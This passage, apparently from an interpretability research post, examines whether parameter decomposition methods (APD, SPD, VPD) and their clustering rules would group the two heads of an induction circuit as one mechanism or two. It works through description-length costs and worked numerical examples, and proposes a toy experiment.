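Without the second reader, removing either head would stop induction and do no other damage. With it, removing head 1 disables both the match and the second reader, while removing head 2 leaves the second reader's contribution to D intact. The last two rows show that induction needs head 1's record at B, while the second reader needs the one at the last A.

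The two readers also use head 1's record on different texts. In D B C A, there is no earlier A to match, but the second reader still uses the record to raise the logit of D. The reverse never happens, because the match needs a record to work.

This favours counting two units. But the heads are the same as in the original model, where we had no such reason to separate them, so we can't settle the question by examining only the two heads and the link between them. The answer depends on what else reads the first head's output, and how often.

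### Components that can cover every layer

Braun and colleagues let description length decide. An APD component has an entry for every weight in the network, so a single component could contain both heads. Ideally, the cost of describing what the network does on one input would be

$$\sum_{c \text{ in use}} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of components and $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in matrix $l$. The logarithm is the number of bits it takes to name a component, and the other term measures the component's complexity. Two rank-one parts that the network uses together take $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits to describe as separate components but only $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ as one. The constant $\alpha$ controls how finely the network is divided. At zero, all the components merge into one, which is the original network. As $\alpha$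 grows, merging becomes harder to justify, until every component has rank one.

If a whole text counts as one input, this measure favours one unit for the original D A B C A model. In the model with the second reader, a merged unit would add head 2's complexity on texts such as D B C A, where the match is useless.

The ideal objective isn't differentiable, so APD approximates it. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output and keeps only the components with the largest estimates. Training then makes the network's output with those components match the original output, while a penalty on singular values keeps the components' ranks low.

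Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks without attention. One network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons split evenly across two MLP layers. APD found components that span both layers, although more of them handled two functions than in a one-layer version. They also built a two-layer network by hand to compute four functions. The decomposition they show is approximately right, but they picked it from many runs, and small changes in the settings often led to very different results.

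Induction would be harder for APD. Braun and colleagues warn that gradients can poorly estimate a component's importance when a softmax is saturated, as head 2's is in D A B C A, so APD might discard the component that contains the match. APD's complexity penalty also still depends partly on how a computation is arranged in layers, because spreading it over two layers can raise its total rank.

### Grouping the parts afterwards

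Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) saves memory by splitting each matrix into subcomponents separately, which leaves grouping the subcomponents for a later step. Bushnaq and colleagues expected to group those that tend to be active together. In their toy models, they already knew the right groups.

In a one-layer network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the number of mechanisms depended on the method and its settings. APD had split the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that act together, which Bushnaq and colleagues count as a single mechanism. They think APD's answer was wrong because the number of active components was poorly chosen. But SPD also produced about one part per function when they made its minimality penalty too strong.

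For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues developed an explicit clustering method. It counts a subcomponent as necessary at a position if its causal importance there exceeds 0.01, and a group as necessary if any of its members is. If group $i$ is necessary at $s_i$ positions and has $r_i$ members, the total cost of $k$ groups is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \left( \log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i \right)$$

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the two terms by imagining two kinds of reader. The logarithm rewards a small set of recurring groups, which helps someone studying many texts, and the second term rewards having as few matrices as possible to inspect, which helps someone studying a single text.

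The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges one pair of groups at a time. It chooses each pair at random, weighted heavily toward those that lower the cost most, so that it is less likely to get stuck with a poor grouping. It continues until everything is in one group and then goes back to the point where merging stopped reducing the cost.

For two single subcomponents, the rule is simple. If the network needs both at $J$ positions and exactly one of them at $X$ positions, merging them lowers the cost when

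$$J \log_2 k > \alpha X$$

Each joint use removes one name from the description, and each separate use adds an unnecessary part to it. This ignores the small effect of having one fewer group.

We can apply this to the second reader. Suppose one subcomponent writes the record of A, another in head 2 reads it, and induction needs both at 20 positions. If the network has 1,024 groups, naming a group takes 10 bits.

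| Positions where only the second reader needs the record | Merge if $\alpha$ is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | no limit |
| 20 | 10 |
| 200 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 |

The more often the second reader uses the record, the stronger the case for two units. But between the extremes, the answer depends on $\alpha$, which is our choice of how to balance the two kinds of description, not a property of the network.

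Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used clustering, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without it. But a subcomponent can be easy to interpret on its own and still belong to a larger mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest that many different decompositions may be equally faithful to the same network, in which case there may be no single right count of its mechanisms. They ran VPD several times with different random seeds and matched each part from one run with its closest counterpart in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.28 for single subcomponents and 0.32 for grouped components, compared with 0.01 for single subcomponents before training. The parts are therefore far more similar across runs than chance would predict, but grouping them increases the similarity only slightly.

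### Why joint activity is a poor guide to induction

The clustering rule counts joint activity one position at a time, but an induction circuit works across positions. We want to find the link from head 1's value subcomponent to head 2's key subcomponent. In Christensen and Smith's toy induction model, the value subcomponent is active at the position corresponding to the first A in D A B C A, and the key subcomponent is active one position later, at the B. $J$ is therefore zero, and no positive value of $\alpha$ would merge the two subcomponents.

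Instead, the rule would readily group head 1's query with head 2's key, because both are active at B. That group spans two layers but leaves out the part that reads A. Even head 1's key and value might end up in separate groups, because Christensen and Smith's figures imply that the key subcomponent is active at about 12 positions in each 64-token text and the value subcomponent at only one.

Decomposing head 1's output matrix as well, as VPD does, would help. The subcomponent that writes the record is active at B, where head 2's key subcomponent reads it, so their joint activity could reveal the connection between them. But head 1's value subcomponent, which reads A, and head 2's query subcomponent, which is active at the last A, would still act at positions other than B.

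Subcomponents that are nearly always active cause a different problem. The two behind previous-token attention in the VPD model are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. With about 10,000 groups, the rule would merge these two for any $\alpha$ up to about 360. If a subcomponent for an induction match were important on 1% of tokens, the rule would merge it with the less frequent of the two only for $\alpha$ below about 0.14. The rule would therefore probably keep the match separate, which is reasonable if previous-token attention has many uses. But it would also keep any other rare subcomponent separate, whether or not that subcomponent reads the record.

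One way to include position would be to count pairs of subcomponents along the attention pattern. For a value subcomponent $V$ in layer 1 and a key subcomponent $K$ in layer 2, we could replace $J$ with

$$\sum_{j,l} A^{(1)}_{jl}\; g_V(l)\; g_K(j)$$

where $g$ is the causal importance at a position. In D A B C A, head 1 attends from B to the first A with a weight of 1, so this pair would contribute 1 instead of zero. We would still need to check the weights, since head 2's key might read something else at B.

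None of the four papers that developed parameter decomposition from APD to VPD clusters an induction circuit. Christensen and Smith's model is small enough to try this on, but its task couldn't show whether the circuit is one unit or two, because every text requires induction and none requires the first head's record of the previous token for anything else. A better test would add texts without a repeated marker, on which the model has to use the previous token for another purpose. Researchers could then vary how often those texts occur and see when the clustering separates the two heads.
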